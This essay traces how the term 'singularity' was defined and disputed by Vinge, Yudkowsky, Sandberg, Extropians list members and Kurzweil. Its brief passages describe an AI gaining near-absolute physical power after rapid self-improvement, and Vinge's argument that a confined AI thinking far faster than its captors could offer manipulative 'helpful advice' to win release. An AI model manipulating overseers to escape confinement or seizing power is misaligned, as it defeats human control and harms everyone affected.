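The Singularity Institute's definition was in print by 15 June 2001, when the institute published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length work on how to design an AI that would reliably benefit humans. Its glossary defines the Singularity as the transition in human history marked by "the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence". Yudkowsky wrote that this transition would end an era of "strictly human intelligence" that had lasted fifty thousand years, and that if one had to divide the history of intelligent life from Earth into two parts, the line would go there.

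This is the earliest dated copy of the definition found so far. The more familiar wording, "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence", is equivalent but harder to date. The website Explaining the Future attributes it to the institute. The same wording also opens *What is the Singularity?*, a November 2010 blog post that looks like a copy of the institute's introduction. The post names AI as the route people mention most often, then lists links between brains and computers, biological changes to the brain, genetic engineering, and scanning a brain in enough detail to run it on a computer.

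Both resemble a sentence near the beginning of Vinge's 1993 essay, where he gave the "precise cause" of the coming change as "the imminent creation by technology of entities with greater-than-human intelligence". The institute defined the singularity itself with nearly the same phrase Vinge had used for the cause of the change.

The glossary entry needs the word "technological" because, without it, the birth of any child who grew up to be cleverer than everyone before would count as a singularity. The entry does not require that progress speed up, that greater intelligence produce still greater intelligence, that people fail to predict the outcome, or that the new mind be a machine.

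Yudkowsky still had strong opinions about most of these things. Elsewhere in *Creating Friendly AI* he wrote that he expected an "ultrarapid takeoff", in which a single AI improves itself, becomes superintelligent and develops nanotechnology as quickly as the physical steps allow. It would then have, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world. He treated this as the default scenario because he thought it was the most likely as well as the most dangerous. But it was now a forecast about the singularity, and the definition would still hold if the forecast turned out wrong. Three years earlier, Bostrom had asked Vinge to separate the two in much the same way.

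The book's purpose may help explain why the entry doesn't mention unpredictability. Yudkowsky wanted programmers to influence what a superintelligence would do, and he described one possible result in some detail, a "Sysop" that would act as the operating system for all the matter in human space and make it physically impossible to kill, harm or alter people without their permission. A plan like this makes sense only if people can know something about life after the singularity. But Yudkowsky still thought predictions would fail, and he put that idea back into the definition the following year.

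### The thread of July 2001

On 29 July 2001, in an Extropians thread about the Big Bang, Stirling Westrup challenged Yudkowsky's statement that the singularity by definition happens "as soon as any greater-than-human intelligence comes into existence - big or small". Yudkowsky added that the intelligence had to be "genuine, hardware transhumanity" and "not just humans put together in interesting shapes". This condition excludes the superorganism of people and machines that Vinge called Metaman and had counted as a singularity in 1998. It also excludes improved collective intelligence, which was enough for a singularity in Sandberg's view.

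Westrup asked whose definition this was. He would agree that the singularity had occurred once a mind could improve its own intelligence enough to become a "Power", the name for godlike minds in Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. He might also accept broader definitions, and he saw no reason to rule out humans in interesting shapes. His main condition was close to the one Yudkowsky himself had used in 1998.

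The next morning another member, Newstrom (2001), began a thread titled *What is the singularity?* and quoted a puzzled message from Spike Jones. Jones had realised that he had misunderstood the term when he saw "Eli's definition", which he took to be the point when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence. He wasn't convinced that a very capable machine would automatically start improving itself, because he couldn't think what would motivate it.

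Newstrom doubted this was the original meaning. He suspected that some people had decided AI would be the earliest and most likely cause of the singularity, and had then concluded that the word referred to AI. He remembered a more general meaning, in which any exponential curve soon becomes almost vertical and nobody can predict what comes after that. He thought self-modifying AI might produce such growth, but so might runaway nanotechnology or "the advent of a true religion". He also listed strange matter destroying the universe, and the Big Crunch. He asked whether anyone else remembered this meaning or whether he was having false memories.

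Newstrom's version is mathematically flawed because an exponential curve never becomes vertical, and where it looks vertical depends on the scale of the graph. His list of causes is also so broad that they have little in common except that people could not predict what would come after them.

E. Shaun Russell, the Extropy Institute's operations officer, assured Newstrom that he was not alone. Russell had watched the term become "more slippery and malleable" over the years, depending on who was using it. Instead of simply saying that he didn't believe in the singularity, he now had to say that he didn't believe in "a Yudkowskian Singularity, a Smart Singularity", and various others.

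The second name probably refers to the futurist John Smart. Smart's February 2001 essay in the Kurzweil Library, *What is the Singularity?*, places the idea in the history of thinking about accelerating change, alongside Moore's law and Alvin Toffler's 1970 book *Future Shock*. Russell thought that most theorists overlooked how well people adapt. He suggested that human adaptability had so far kept pace with technology, and he wanted to know when it would stop.

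Seventeen minutes after Russell's message, Yudkowsky posted his letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, without further comment.

Sandberg answered Newstrom later that morning with a joke. He said Newstrom must come from a parallel universe where Vinge was mainly interested in intelligence amplification and merely suggested that there might be other routes to the singularity. In his own universe, Sandberg said, the list was mainly discussing Jeremy Rifkin's idea of the singularity, "mainly wildly evolving AI", while Vinge wrote dystopian fiction about a predictable and static future.

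The joke works because the parallel universe closely resembles the real one. Vinge had devoted much of his 1993 essay to intelligence amplification, and Rifkin was a well-known critic of biotechnology, not a theorist of the singularity. Sandberg did not mention Yudkowsky, but his serious complaint was that the list had become preoccupied with AI and lost sight of what had interested Vinge.

Jones's complaint would be unfair as a description of Yudkowsky's definition, which covered enhanced humans as well as machines. But Jones was not the only one to think it covered only machines. That evening J. R. Molloy told the list that by Yudkowsky's definition the singularity comes when AI exceeds the intelligence of the smartest humans. Michael Butler corrected him, writing that a superintelligence need not be an AI and that he believed Yudkowsky agreed. Butler thought this was one of the main reasons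 Yudkowsky was trying to get there first *with* an AI. The mistake was easy to make, since Yudkowsky worked for an institute for artificial intelligence and had just published a very long book about how to make AI safe.

Other members offered more definitions. Butler's own working definition was that everything seems to be happening at once and the rate of change becomes "so great as to be incalculable". Brent Allsop distinguished an approaching singularity from a possible later one in which everyone becomes omnipotent and omniscient, as in the Omega Point. A member called Zero Powers remembered Vinge's singularity as the point beyond which nobody could predict anything, and linked to Vinge's 1993 essay.

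Lee Corbin used "Singularity" with a capital S to mean a few moments of transformation that would affect everyone on Earth, and "singularity" with a small s to mean a single entity that rapidly transcends. He conceded that neither matched Vinge's usage very well, but added that "there may be no going back."

This exasperated Damien Broderick, who had explained the term at length in *The Spike*. He replied, "Godawmighty, you work your fingers to the bone, and then--", and pasted in a passage from the book reporting what Vinge had told him. Vinge had used "singularity" to mean a place where a model of physical reality fails, and had also liked that some singularities in general relativity are unknowable. But he called his own technological singularity "really quite limited". He thought it plausible that people would bring about superhuman intelligences in the near historical future, and that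 predicting what came afterward would be qualitatively different from earlier futurism. He did not "necessarily see any vertical asymptotes".

The Singularity, as Vinge explained it, does not require Newstrom's wall of infinite growth. His explanation supports Yudkowsky's view of which event matters and gives the failure of prediction as the reason for the name. Yudkowsky's letter contained both points, so on this evidence it was closer to Vinge's view than most of the thread was.

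Broderick, however, had gone on to write that enthusiasts such as himself were taking the idea "much farther than Vinge". Corbin found the passage clear but was not satisfied, and in another message he asked Broderick how people *ought* to use the word, and whether it should mean the same with and without the capital. Quoting Vinge could establish the word's original meaning, but not whether the list should return to it.

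### "A noncanonical mutant spinoff meme"

In December 2001 the Extropy Institute was collecting definitions for a lexicon. On Christmas Eve, Yudkowsky sent in nine, some for terms he credited to other people, and asked why the institute couldn't just borrow Sandberg's glossary. None of the nine defined "Singularity", but two show how his use of the word had changed.

Yudkowsky defined a "hard takeoff" as a singularity that happens over hours or weeks rather than months or decades. The term is useful only if slower singularities are possible. He thought most hard takeoffs would involve AI, because an AI could quickly take over more computing power and rewrite its own source code. Its components would also operate two billion times a second, ten million times as fast as a neuron that fires 200 times a second. But he could imagine a hard takeoff starting from links between brains and computers.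 He also included "seed AI", his term for a program that repeatedly improves itself. Since speed and feedback had separate names, the meaning of "singularity" no longer had to include either.

The Extropy Institute still defined the singularity by acceleration in the lexicon entry that More posted the same month. At the end of 2001, the two institutes were giving the public different definitions.

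Yudkowsky made his bluntest statement the following March. A list member named John B had written that as technology increases, our grasp of it decreases, and the singularity approaches. John B didn't think the singularity required a sudden improvement in human understanding, since nobody could yet build AI or amplify intelligence, or knew the limits of either. He thought people might instead fall further behind until they could no longer adapt.

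Yudkowsky answered on 20 March 2002 that the singularity "*is* IA and AI, by definition". He defined it as the point at which technology improves on human intelligence, together with "the subsequent breakdown of our current models". He said this was Vinge's original definition and that the acceleration version came later, and he dismissed that version as "a noncanonical mutant spinoff meme".

The word "noncanonical" implies that someone has the authority to decide what is canonical. In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky had denied that he, Vinge or the Singularity Institute had any authority over other Singularitarians, and he had allowed people who defined the singularity by acceleration to join them. The two positions are compatible, because a movement can accept members who use a word incorrectly. But he was more tolerant of other definitions when he was looking for allies than when he was arguing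 about what the word meant.

### What drove the change?

Yudkowsky wanted to control the word's meaning. He corrected other people's usage in a magazine in 2000 and on the mailing list in 2001 and 2002, and he wrote the institute's glossary. He influenced at least one person, Jones, who said he had revised his understanding after seeing Yudkowsky's definition, though Jones took the definition to be about machines alone.

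The Singularity Institute probably also helped spread this definition, because newcomers would assume that an organisation with the word in its name knew what it meant. This is an inference, and the July 2001 thread gives it little support. Jones, Molloy, Butler and Russell all associated the definition with Yudkowsky personally, and none of them mentioned the institute. Yudkowsky's prolific advocacy seems to have mattered more at that stage than his employer did. The institute's name may have had more influence later, on readers who had never seen the Extropians list.

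The new activist identity is a weaker explanation than it first appears, because people could adopt it without defining the singularity as smarter-than-human intelligence. Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)* describes a Singularitarian exactly as Yudkowsky wanted: someone who works to produce the singularity and does not merely expect it. The FAQ is undated, but it discusses Friendly AI, a term Yudkowsky dated to 2000, so it cannot be much earlier than that.

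Yet Worley defined the singularity itself as "the time when technology progresses infinitely fast". He began with the shrinking gaps between inventions, from millions of years to develop language to a few more millennia for the printing press, a few centuries for digital computers, and a couple of decades for the internet. Extrapolating from these, he expected progress eventually to take essentially no time. To explain how this could happen, he used a version of the doubling series, in which an AI keeps designing faster processors for itself. Worley was an ally of Yudkowsky, but he was still using this argument to introduce people to the subject after Yudkowsky had called it half-serious and partly blamed it for the confusion.

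Some evidence of the narrower meaning comes from SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky had started for people already at ease with the most extreme transhumanist ideas. *Paths to the Singularity*, a post from about January 2002, lists several technologies, any one of which could set off the singularity. The singularity "brings S into existence", where S is apparently a superintelligence. S can then introduce all the other technologies at once. If S stays hidden at first, humans will think that all the technologies happened to mature at the same time.

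In this scenario, the sudden burst of progress is only the outward sign of a new mind's arrival. This fits Yudkowsky's view that intelligence is fundamental and acceleration is secondary. A single post cannot show how the rest of SL4 used the word.

Yudkowsky did not explain in any of these writings why he dropped feedback from his own definition. The most likely reason is in the *Principles*, where he wanted people with very different expectations to work towards the same event. They could agree on that goal without first settling whether the first greater-than-human mind would go on to improve itself, a question Yudkowsky and More had failed to settle in 1998.

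## Who read Vinge correctly, and what difference did the definition make?

Sandberg and Yudkowsky disagreed about what Vinge had originally meant by "the Singularity". Sandberg said in 1998 that it was the point where intelligence amplification makes development accelerate enormously. Yudkowsky said in 2002 that Vinge had meant the point when technology improves on human intelligence, and that the idea of acceleration was added later. Neither quoted Vinge in support.

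### Yudkowsky's claim

Yudkowsky read Vinge correctly on the central point. Vinge (1993) named greater-than-human intelligence as the cause of the coming change and called superhumanity the essence of the singularity. The earlier passage that Yudkowsky quoted in his letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal* also ties the singularity to the creation of intelligences greater than our own.

Acceleration was part of the idea from early on. Ulam published von Neumann's remark about it in 1958, a quarter of a century before Vinge first used "singularity" in print, and Vinge quotes that remark in his 1993 essay. He also begins the body of the essay with acceleration, which he calls "the central feature of this century". The Extropians' lexicon also defined the singularity by acceleration, probably by 1994, when More says it was last really updated.

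"Latecomer" is defensible if it means only that Vinge tied the word "singularity" to greater intelligence before his readers began to define it by speed alone. "Mutant spinoff" is still too harsh, because those readers had found the idea of speed in Vinge. He wrote that the singularity "involves an intellectual runaway" and would therefore probably happen faster than any earlier technical revolution. They mistook this consequence for the singularity itself.

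Yudkowsky's 2002 wording is also looser than Vinge's. If we take it literally, technology began to improve on human intelligence long ago. Vinge wrote that whenever we get better at finding information and passing it on, we have "in some sense" achieved an increase over natural intelligence. He still put the singularity in the future, because he required the result to be superhuman.

On networks, by contrast, Yudkowsky was the stricter of the two, since he did not count combinations of humans.

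### Sandberg's claim

Sandberg was right that Vinge's singularity did not depend on AI. Vinge complained mildly in the essay that people who speak of creating superhumanly intelligent beings "are usually imagining an AI project", and he listed alternatives. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, and office networks to make a team more effective than its members. He suggested treating such a group's activity as a "combination organism". He also thought the computer systems of 1993 would collapse under their own complexity if the people who ran them couldn't consult the "group mind" of Usenet, an early system of internet discussion groups.

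In all of these, ordinary people solve problems better together, which is what Sandberg meant by collective intelligence. But Vinge offered them as steps towards superhumanity, which Sandberg left out.

He also put acceleration into the definition, whereas Vinge had treated it as a result. He described unpredictability as a topic that Vinge took up later, but the failure of understanding was Vinge's reason for the name from the beginning.

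Sandberg's reading fits better with the September 1998 discussion, in which Vinge counted the Metaman superorganism as a singularity. Sandberg had contributed to that discussion and may have had it in mind three months later. But a superorganism is still an entity of some kind, and collective progress could speed up without producing one.

Yudkowsky was closer to Vinge on what the singularity is, and Sandberg was closer on how many ways there are to reach it and how gradual it might be. Both were wrong about the place of acceleration in Vinge's idea. Yudkowsky treated it as something added from outside, while Sandberg treated it as the core.

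### Five futures

The definitions are easier to compare by applying them to particular cases. Imagine five futures:

- Networked humanity: people, computers and institutions become far better at solving problems together, and progress speeds up enormously, but no superhuman mind exists.
- Stalled AI: somebody builds an AI slightly more intelligent than any human, and neither it nor anyone else can improve on it.
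- Nanotechnology boom: factories build almost anything atom by atom, and wealth explodes, but nobody is smarter than before.
- Predictable superintelligence: minds far beyond ours improve themselves and transform the world, but people foresaw most of what they do.
- Peak and slowdown: ordinary human minds push technology forward faster and faster until it nears physical limits, and then progress slows.

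The table gives a verdict on whether each future contains a singularity. A question mark means that the texts leave real doubt.

| Definition | Networked humanity | Stalled AI | Nanotechnology boom | Predictable superintelligence | Peak and slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vinge, 1993 and 1998 | Probably not (?): a network must wake up, but he counted Metaman | Probably (?): it is superhuman, but there is no runaway | No: riches without superhumanity | Probably (?): superhuman minds exist, but we understand them | No: no superhuman mind |
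| Yudkowsky, 1998 | No: the loop contains no smarter minds | Probably not (?): feedback stops, but a transhuman exists | No: minds do not improve | Probably (?): feedback ran away, but he also listed unknowability | No: no runaway in intelligence |
| Yudkowsky, 2000 to 2002 | No: he excluded combinations of humans | Yes: any greater-than-human mind is enough | No: nobody is smarter | Unclear (?): he sometimes included the failure of prediction | No: nobody is smarter |
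| Sandberg's process | Yes: collective intelligence grows fast | Probably not (?): one mind may add little to the feedback | Probably (?): technology feeds on itself, but knowledge and people may lag | Yes: feedback grows, and predictability is irrelevant | Probably (?): but only until feedback weakens |
| Extropian inflexion point | Only when progress peaks | No: a new mind is not a peak | Only if the boom is the peak | Only when progress peaks | Yes: this is the definition |

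The stalled AI is the hardest case for Vinge. His essay distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours running faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. He asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of "doggy living", would ever reach a human insight. An AI slightly smarter than us falls between the two. But in 1998 Vinge wrote that even if sped-up copies of human minds were all we had, "a form of superhumanity would exist" as far as the outside world was concerned. If he called them superhuman, he would probably have said the same of an AI that was actually smarter. Some doubt remains because he also called the intellectual runaway the essence of the singularity.

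The same case shows how much Yudkowsky's definition changed once he stopped requiring a runaway. In 1998 he had little reason to worry about the case, because he expected any stall near the human level to be temporary. He thought a seed AI might get stuck there while computing power doubled two or three more times, and guessed that it would break through within ten years at most.

Yudkowsky also considered something close to the nanotechnology boom. In a scenario he called "The Pause", somebody develops full-scale nanotechnology so far ahead of everyone else that they control the material world. They confiscate all other advanced technology and declare a thousand-year holiday, during which nobody ages or becomes superintelligent. Yudkowsky listed this among the things that might shield humanity from the singularity, so he plainly did not regard such powerful technology as itself a singularity.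 Krieger and colleagues, by contrast, report in the Extropians' FAQ that some people expect nanotechnology to cause the singularity. Krieger and colleagues also point out that a machine able to build even 99% of its own parts would have dramatic economic effects.

Bostrom raised the case of a predictable superintelligence in 1998. Whether it would count as a Singularity remains unclear for both Vinge and Yudkowsky. Vinge never quite answered Bostrom, and Yudkowsky's statements between 2000 and 2002 differ on whether a Singularity must be unpredictable by definition.

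None of the five futures counts as a singularity without qualification under every definition. But if superintelligence arrived, improved itself, sped up everything else and surprised everyone, and progress eventually slowed at some physical limit, each of the five definitions would apply to some part of that future. Vinge and Yudkowsky expected roughly this, so they seldom needed to decide which part the word "singularity" referred to.

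### What followed from the choice?

The definition affects whether anyone can say that the singularity has begun. If the term means the arrival of the first greater-than-human mind, the singularity had clearly not begun by 2000, but if it means a process or a loss of foresight, the answer is less clear. In October 2000 Adrian Tymes told the Extropians list that most of his friends had given up predicting their personal lives, or what technology would be available, even a year or two ahead. He was tempted to take this as proof that the singularity had started, but did not.

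In the 1998 discussion, two participants disagreed about whether the singularity would ever arrive (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Damien Sullivan thought that it already had, or was under way. He described the market economy as an ocean of human minds that forms huge temporary structures, such as the one that sent people to the Moon, and then dissolves them. A chief executive has only a human consciousness, he wrote, but makes decisions based on superhuman amounts of prior processing. Michael Lorrey thought that the singularity would never arrive, because people can see further ahead as they become more intelligent, so the horizon recedes and "is ALWAYS in the future".

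Vinge's position lies between an event and a process, because he saw the singularity as an event but expected a gradual process to lead up to it. He listed symptoms that should appear beforehand. Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, leaving truly productive work to an ever smaller elite. Ideas would also spread faster. When he began writing in the 1960s, a radical idea seemed to take decades to reach the wider culture, and by 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

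The definition also affects whether trend curves can supply a date. Vinge based his dates largely on hardware, but by his own argument hardware gives only an earliest date, because trends in processor speed don't show how long the software will take to develop. He expected that work to be a "tricky process" with many false starts, and thought self-aware machines would probably not appear until computers were substantially more powerful than brains.

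For the Extropians' inflexion point, the difficulty is mathematical. On a logistic curve with pace r, ceiling K and starting value x₀, growth is fastest at time

t = (1/r) ln(K/x₀ − 1).

Suppose that technology starts at 1 and at first doubles every two years. Its growth peaks after about 20 years if the ceiling K is 1,000, and after about 40 if K is a million. After ten years, the two curves have reached about 31 and 32, which nobody could tell apart with real data. People therefore can't date the peak from the early part of the curve unless they know the limits independently.

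The FAQ also describes a method that doesn't depend on computers, which is to score every important event in history and plot the ones above some cut-off. These events become more frequent towards the present, and the best fit is a function like 1/(T − x), where x is the date and T is a date in the near future at which the function becomes infinite. The FAQ warns that this may be a selection effect, because people remember recent events better and may overrate them. Historians in any century might therefore get a curve that rises steeply in their own lifetime.

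Yudkowsky and Sandberg both rejected the idea that the singularity follows from extrapolating a curve. Yudkowsky had dismissed arguments from Moore's law and said that the graphs had confused people about what the word meant. In August 2001 Dan Clemmensen, another list member, called the singularity a "simple forward extrapolation of well-understood phenomena". Sandberg objected that technology on the largest scale, the self-reinforcing side of intelligence amplification, and their interaction with culture and economics were "hardly simple or well-understood". For Yudkowsky, the singularity was an event that depended on someone working out how to build a mind. Sandberg saw it as a process with too many interacting parts to extrapolate.

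They disagreed sharply over whether one project could bring about the singularity. In September 1998 Yudkowsky wrote that, with as much computing power as a human brain and the help of "a Manhattan Project", he thought he could have a transhuman intelligence running within five years. He expected the singularity to follow between one hour and one year later. With substantially less computing power, he thought he would probably need ten years. He said he believed the singularity would happen because "I, personally, think I can do it", though others might do it too. He offered no evidence for these figures beyond his own judgement of the problem.

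Sandberg named his opposing view "Sandbergism" in February 2001, after Spike Jones suggested, partly in fun, that the list should have some "isms", such as "Yudkowskism" for the belief that strong AI will come before nanotechnology. Sandbergism was the belief that the singularity will be a "swell" involving a large part of society and not a "spike" involving "just a few or one agent". By calling this a belief about the singularity, Sandberg implied that a spike would be a singularity as well. His definition therefore did not rule out Yudkowsky's project, but he thought the project would fail to outrun everyone else.

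Vinge wrote that the precipitating event would probably be unexpected, "perhaps even to the researchers involved", who might think they were only adjusting some parameters, so one laboratory could cause the singularity by accident. But he also thought the internet might bring it about first.

Finally, the definition affects how much people think they can prepare. People who define the Singularity as unpredictable have little they can plan for. When Tymes reported that his friends had given up on prediction, Sandberg replied that this was "really giving up their own rationality". In an undated post to the list, Sandberg suggested mapping out scenarios by listing the possible technologies and working out roughly which depend on which. For example, if reliable nanotechnology makes massively parallel computers cheap, planners should expect the computers soon after the nanotechnology. He admitted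 that the result could get extremely complex.

Vinge was more pessimistic about control. He argued that laws against the technology would only ensure that somebody else got it first, because every advance in automation brings such a large competitive advantage. He did not expect confinement to work either. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by people who think a million times more slowly than they do. One minute for the captors would be nearly two years for the prisoner, who over years of subjective time could surely think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally win release. But he compared the singularity to an avalanche, which small things can trigger. He thought people could still choose some of the initial conditions, even if they couldn't be sure which nudge was right.

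### Was it only an argument about a word?

Much of this dispute is merely verbal, in that it disappears once both sides stop using the word "singularity." Yudkowsky could accept that technology, knowledge and human development reinforce one another, and Sandberg could accept that a greater-than-human mind would be a momentous event. Two people could agree about every detail of the networked future and still disagree about whether to call it a singularity. Vinge saw nothing wrong with several uses of the word. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky argued that people's differing beliefs about the singularity should have little effect on what they did.

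He made a similar point as a joke near the end of the 1998 discussion, in a parody of the King James Bible. In the parody, the singularity reveals itself to three men. Vinge, a mathematician, declares that it is self-referential and so unknowable. Hanson, an economist, expects it to proceed at "a rapid but knowable pace". Yudkowsky loves intelligence and therefore exalts it above all other things. Each man sees the singularity "as if he himself had invented it", and none of them knows the whole truth.

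The parody describes the participants well, but it depicts them all as looking at one thing. The five futures show that they may have been looking at different things, rather than at the same thing from different angles. If networked humanity speeds up and no superhuman mind ever appears, Sandberg's singularity will have happened and Yudkowsky's will not.

Yudkowsky and Sandberg also disagreed about a question of fact. Yudkowsky thought a small group with a self-improving AI could leave the rest of the world behind, and Sandberg doubted it. Changing the definition of "the Singularity" would not have changed either man's view. Hanson's question about how quickly superhuman minds would transform the economy did not depend on the definition either.

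The shared word made it easier to use evidence about one question to answer another. Someone could observe that technology was accelerating, call this the approach of the singularity, and then conclude that superhuman minds were on their way, because "singularity" also meant their arrival. That conclusion seems to follow only because the word changes meaning partway through the argument. Hanson had noticed a related problem in 1998. Many people saw big, fast change coming, but few seemed to agree on what it was or why they expected it.

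A definition can also affect what people work on. *The Plan to Singularity* gives the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as the "old definition" and separately defines the singularity as a goal: the existence of at least one transhuman powerful enough to avert catastrophe. A project can aim for that. Yudkowsky set a target date of 2010, explained why 2005 would be better, and argued that developing AI was easier than enhancing human intelligence. Nobody could write a comparable plan for Sandberg's process, because it has no end point and involves all of society. People who thought of the singularity his way had more reason to work on how technologies spread, who gets access to them, and how they depend on one another.

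However, the evidence that the definition caused the effort is weak, at least in Yudkowsky's case. He already expected AI to come first in September 1998, when he still defined the singularity by runaway feedback, and he had wanted to hurry the singularity along since 1996. His priorities came before his narrower definition and probably helped shape it. But a newcomer who first met the word in the institute's glossary would learn that the important event was the creation of a mind, and might never ask whether a faster, better-connected humanity deserved the same attention.

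## How did Yudkowsky and Sandberg sort the rival meanings in 2007 and 2010?

In 2002 Yudkowsky had dismissed the idea of accelerating change as a "mutant spinoff" of the singularity's real meaning. In 2005 the idea reached a mass audience through *The Singularity Is Near*, a bestseller by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its publisher, Penguin Random House, quotes favourable reviews from four large American newspapers. Yudkowsky had corrected members of the Extropians list one at a time, but he could not do that with Kurzweil's readers. He sorted the meanings into three schools instead, and Sandberg later listed nine meanings.

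### Kurzweil's singularity

In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his book, Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a future period when technology changes so quickly, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He wrote that growth rates "will still be finite" but high enough to look like a rupture to unenhanced humans.

His main evidence was that the rate at which people replace one basic technical approach with another doubles every decade. At the pace of the year 2000, he estimated, the whole twentieth century amounted to about 20 years of progress, and the twenty-first would amount to about 20,000. His figures come out if each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end:

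10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

Smooth growth gives about 14,800. Either way, if the doubling continues for a hundred years, there is roughly a thousand times as much progress in the new century as in the old one.

Kurzweil also used the word in other senses. He expected machines to redesign themselves in faster and faster cycles, and people to merge with their machines. He wrote that we cannot see past the singularity's "event horizon", though he found it "difficult, although not impossible" to do so himself. *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity is Near*, a post on LessWrong, describes his singularity as vaguer than that of earlier writers, who it says meant the arrival of machine superintelligence. That account of earlier writers is too narrow, since Vinge also counted enhanced humans and the Extropians' FAQ did not require superintelligence. But the criticism of vagueness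 is fair, because Kurzweil's phrases "so rapid" and "so deep" set no threshold.

In 2000, Yudkowsky redefined "singularitarian" to mean only someone who works to bring the singularity about. Kurzweil later changed the meaning to anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life.

### The three schools

Yudkowsky presented his classification in September 2007 at the second Singularity Summit, which the Singularity Institute held in San Francisco for about 600 people. He also wrote it up in a short essay, "Three Major Singularity Schools", on the blog of the institute, now called MIRI (MIRI, 2007). For each school he gave a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

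The first school is Accelerating Change. Its core claim is that technology feeds on itself and therefore speeds up, so people are wrong to expect only about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lifetimes. Its strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a given technology, including artificial intelligence, will arrive. Yudkowsky named Kurzweil and John Smart as advocates, and listed Alvin Toffler with a question mark.

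Yudkowsky called the second school the Event Horizon. Its starting point is that humans have been the most intelligent beings on the planet for a hundred thousand years, and their brains have produced all its technology. The core claim is that technology will soon improve on those brains, making the future different in kind from one that only has better gadgets. The strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future, because predicting what a superhuman mind will do requires being at least as intelligent, just as predicting the chess computer Deep Blue's moves requires playing chess as well as it does. Yudkowsky listed only Vinge as an advocate.

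The third meaning is the Intelligence Explosion, under which Yudkowsky listed I. J. Good and himself. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that makes minds smarter than the smartest humans creates a feedback loop. For example, people with brain-computer interfaces would probably use their improved minds to design better interfaces. In the strong version, each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. The loop then runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and produces superintelligence before reaching any physical limit. In 1998, Yudkowsky had already set almost the same condition for a runaway loop.

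Yudkowsky wrote that the three core claims support one another, but didn't explain how. Bailey (2007) quotes him as saying that they "don't imply each other or require each other" in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, a report on the Summit for the magazine *Reason*. How they support one another is fairly easy to work out. If technology is speeding up, it will improve on human brains sooner. If improved minds then improve themselves further, they will end up well beyond ours, not just slightly ahead, and this makes a very strange future more likely.

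Even a core claim can be wrong. At the same Summit, Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, pointed out that world output had grown at a fairly steady 1.6% a year for a century, and that life expectancy showed no acceleration either. Kurzweil replied that he was generally talking about information technology, and that output figures don't capture how much more capable products have become. His second point is a good one, but the first makes his claim narrower than his definition of the singularity, which concerns the whole of human life.

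### A forecast for 2099

Yudkowsky thought that the strong claims, unlike the core ones, tend to contradict one another. His example was someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. Kurzweil made a prediction of this kind when he forecast that by the end of the century the non-biological part of our intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence.

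A simpler forecast shows the conflict more clearly. Suppose computers match the human brain in 2029 and their power doubles every two years. By 2099 it will have doubled 35 times, making a computer about 34 billion times as powerful as a brain. But if AIs take over the design work in 2029, and each doubling takes them the same amount of thinking, Yudkowsky's 1996 series applies and all 35 doublings fit into less than four years, so computers would reach the 2099 level by 2033. If the strong Event Horizon claim is true, there is no basis for either forecast.

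Kurzweil had an answer to the second forecast. He acknowledged that technology would eventually change too quickly for human designers to keep up, but he thought the shift to non-biological intelligence would let the trend continue. Both men expected AI to take over the design of computers, but Kurzweil expected this to keep progress on its curve, while Yudkowsky expected it to push progress far above the curve. The two strong claims conflict on a matter of fact, and who is right depends on how much harder each doubling is than the last.

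The conflict with the Event Horizon is less serious, and it arises only because Yudkowsky stated the strong Event Horizon claim in absolute terms. Someone who cannot foresee Deep Blue's moves can still foresee that it will win. Similarly, a forecaster could predict how much computing power will exist in 2099 and still admit to having no idea what anyone will do with it or what the minds of that year will want.

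Vinge, the only advocate Yudkowsky named for the Event Horizon school, no longer made its strong claim that the future would be absolutely unpredictable. By 1998 he had weakened this to "less understandable", and in his 2005 lecture notes he still wrote only "less knowable/predictable than before". He therefore belongs to the school only for its core claim. He also classed Kurzweil's book under soft takeoffs. He thought a hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours.

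### Premises and conclusions

Yudkowsky had heard many other definitions of the singularity and thought that most of them lacked separate premises and conclusions. He singled out the Extropians' FAQ, which defines the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest. He asked what makes this an interesting point in history, apart from its definition, and what follows from it. He argued that a school of thought needs "an internal structure of argument, not just a definition".

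This is slightly unfair to the FAQ, which does have premises. It assumes that more people and better tools speed up invention until physical limits slow it down, and it follows that progress will peak. But the FAQ doesn't give any consequence of the peak that would matter to people living through it.

Yudkowsky's own work does worse on the same test. The Singularity Institute's definition, the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, also names an event without giving a reason to expect it or an account of what it would lead to. The definition is not one of his three schools, though he didn't mention this. Smarter-than-human minds appear in the core claims of both the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion, but as one step in an argument.

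Yudkowsky also said that the word originally meant Vinge's Event Horizon thesis. He had credited Vinge with the original definition in 2002 too, but back then he used it himself. Now he sided with Good instead, who had never used the word. In a sense he had returned to his position of 1998, when he defined the singularity by runaway feedback, but he now had a separate name for the feedback and no longer needed "singularity" for it. He also no longer called accelerating change a mutant. He was annoyed by people who mashed the three schools into "Singularity paste", and even more by those who knew none of the schools and dismissed the whole subject as a religion for geeks.

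Futurismic's *The three schools of Singularitarianism* reports that when Kurzweil announced his Singularity University, the transhumanist writer Michael Anissimov used the three-schools classification to argue that competing interpretations had left the word "Singularity" without any useful meaning.

### Sandberg's nine meanings

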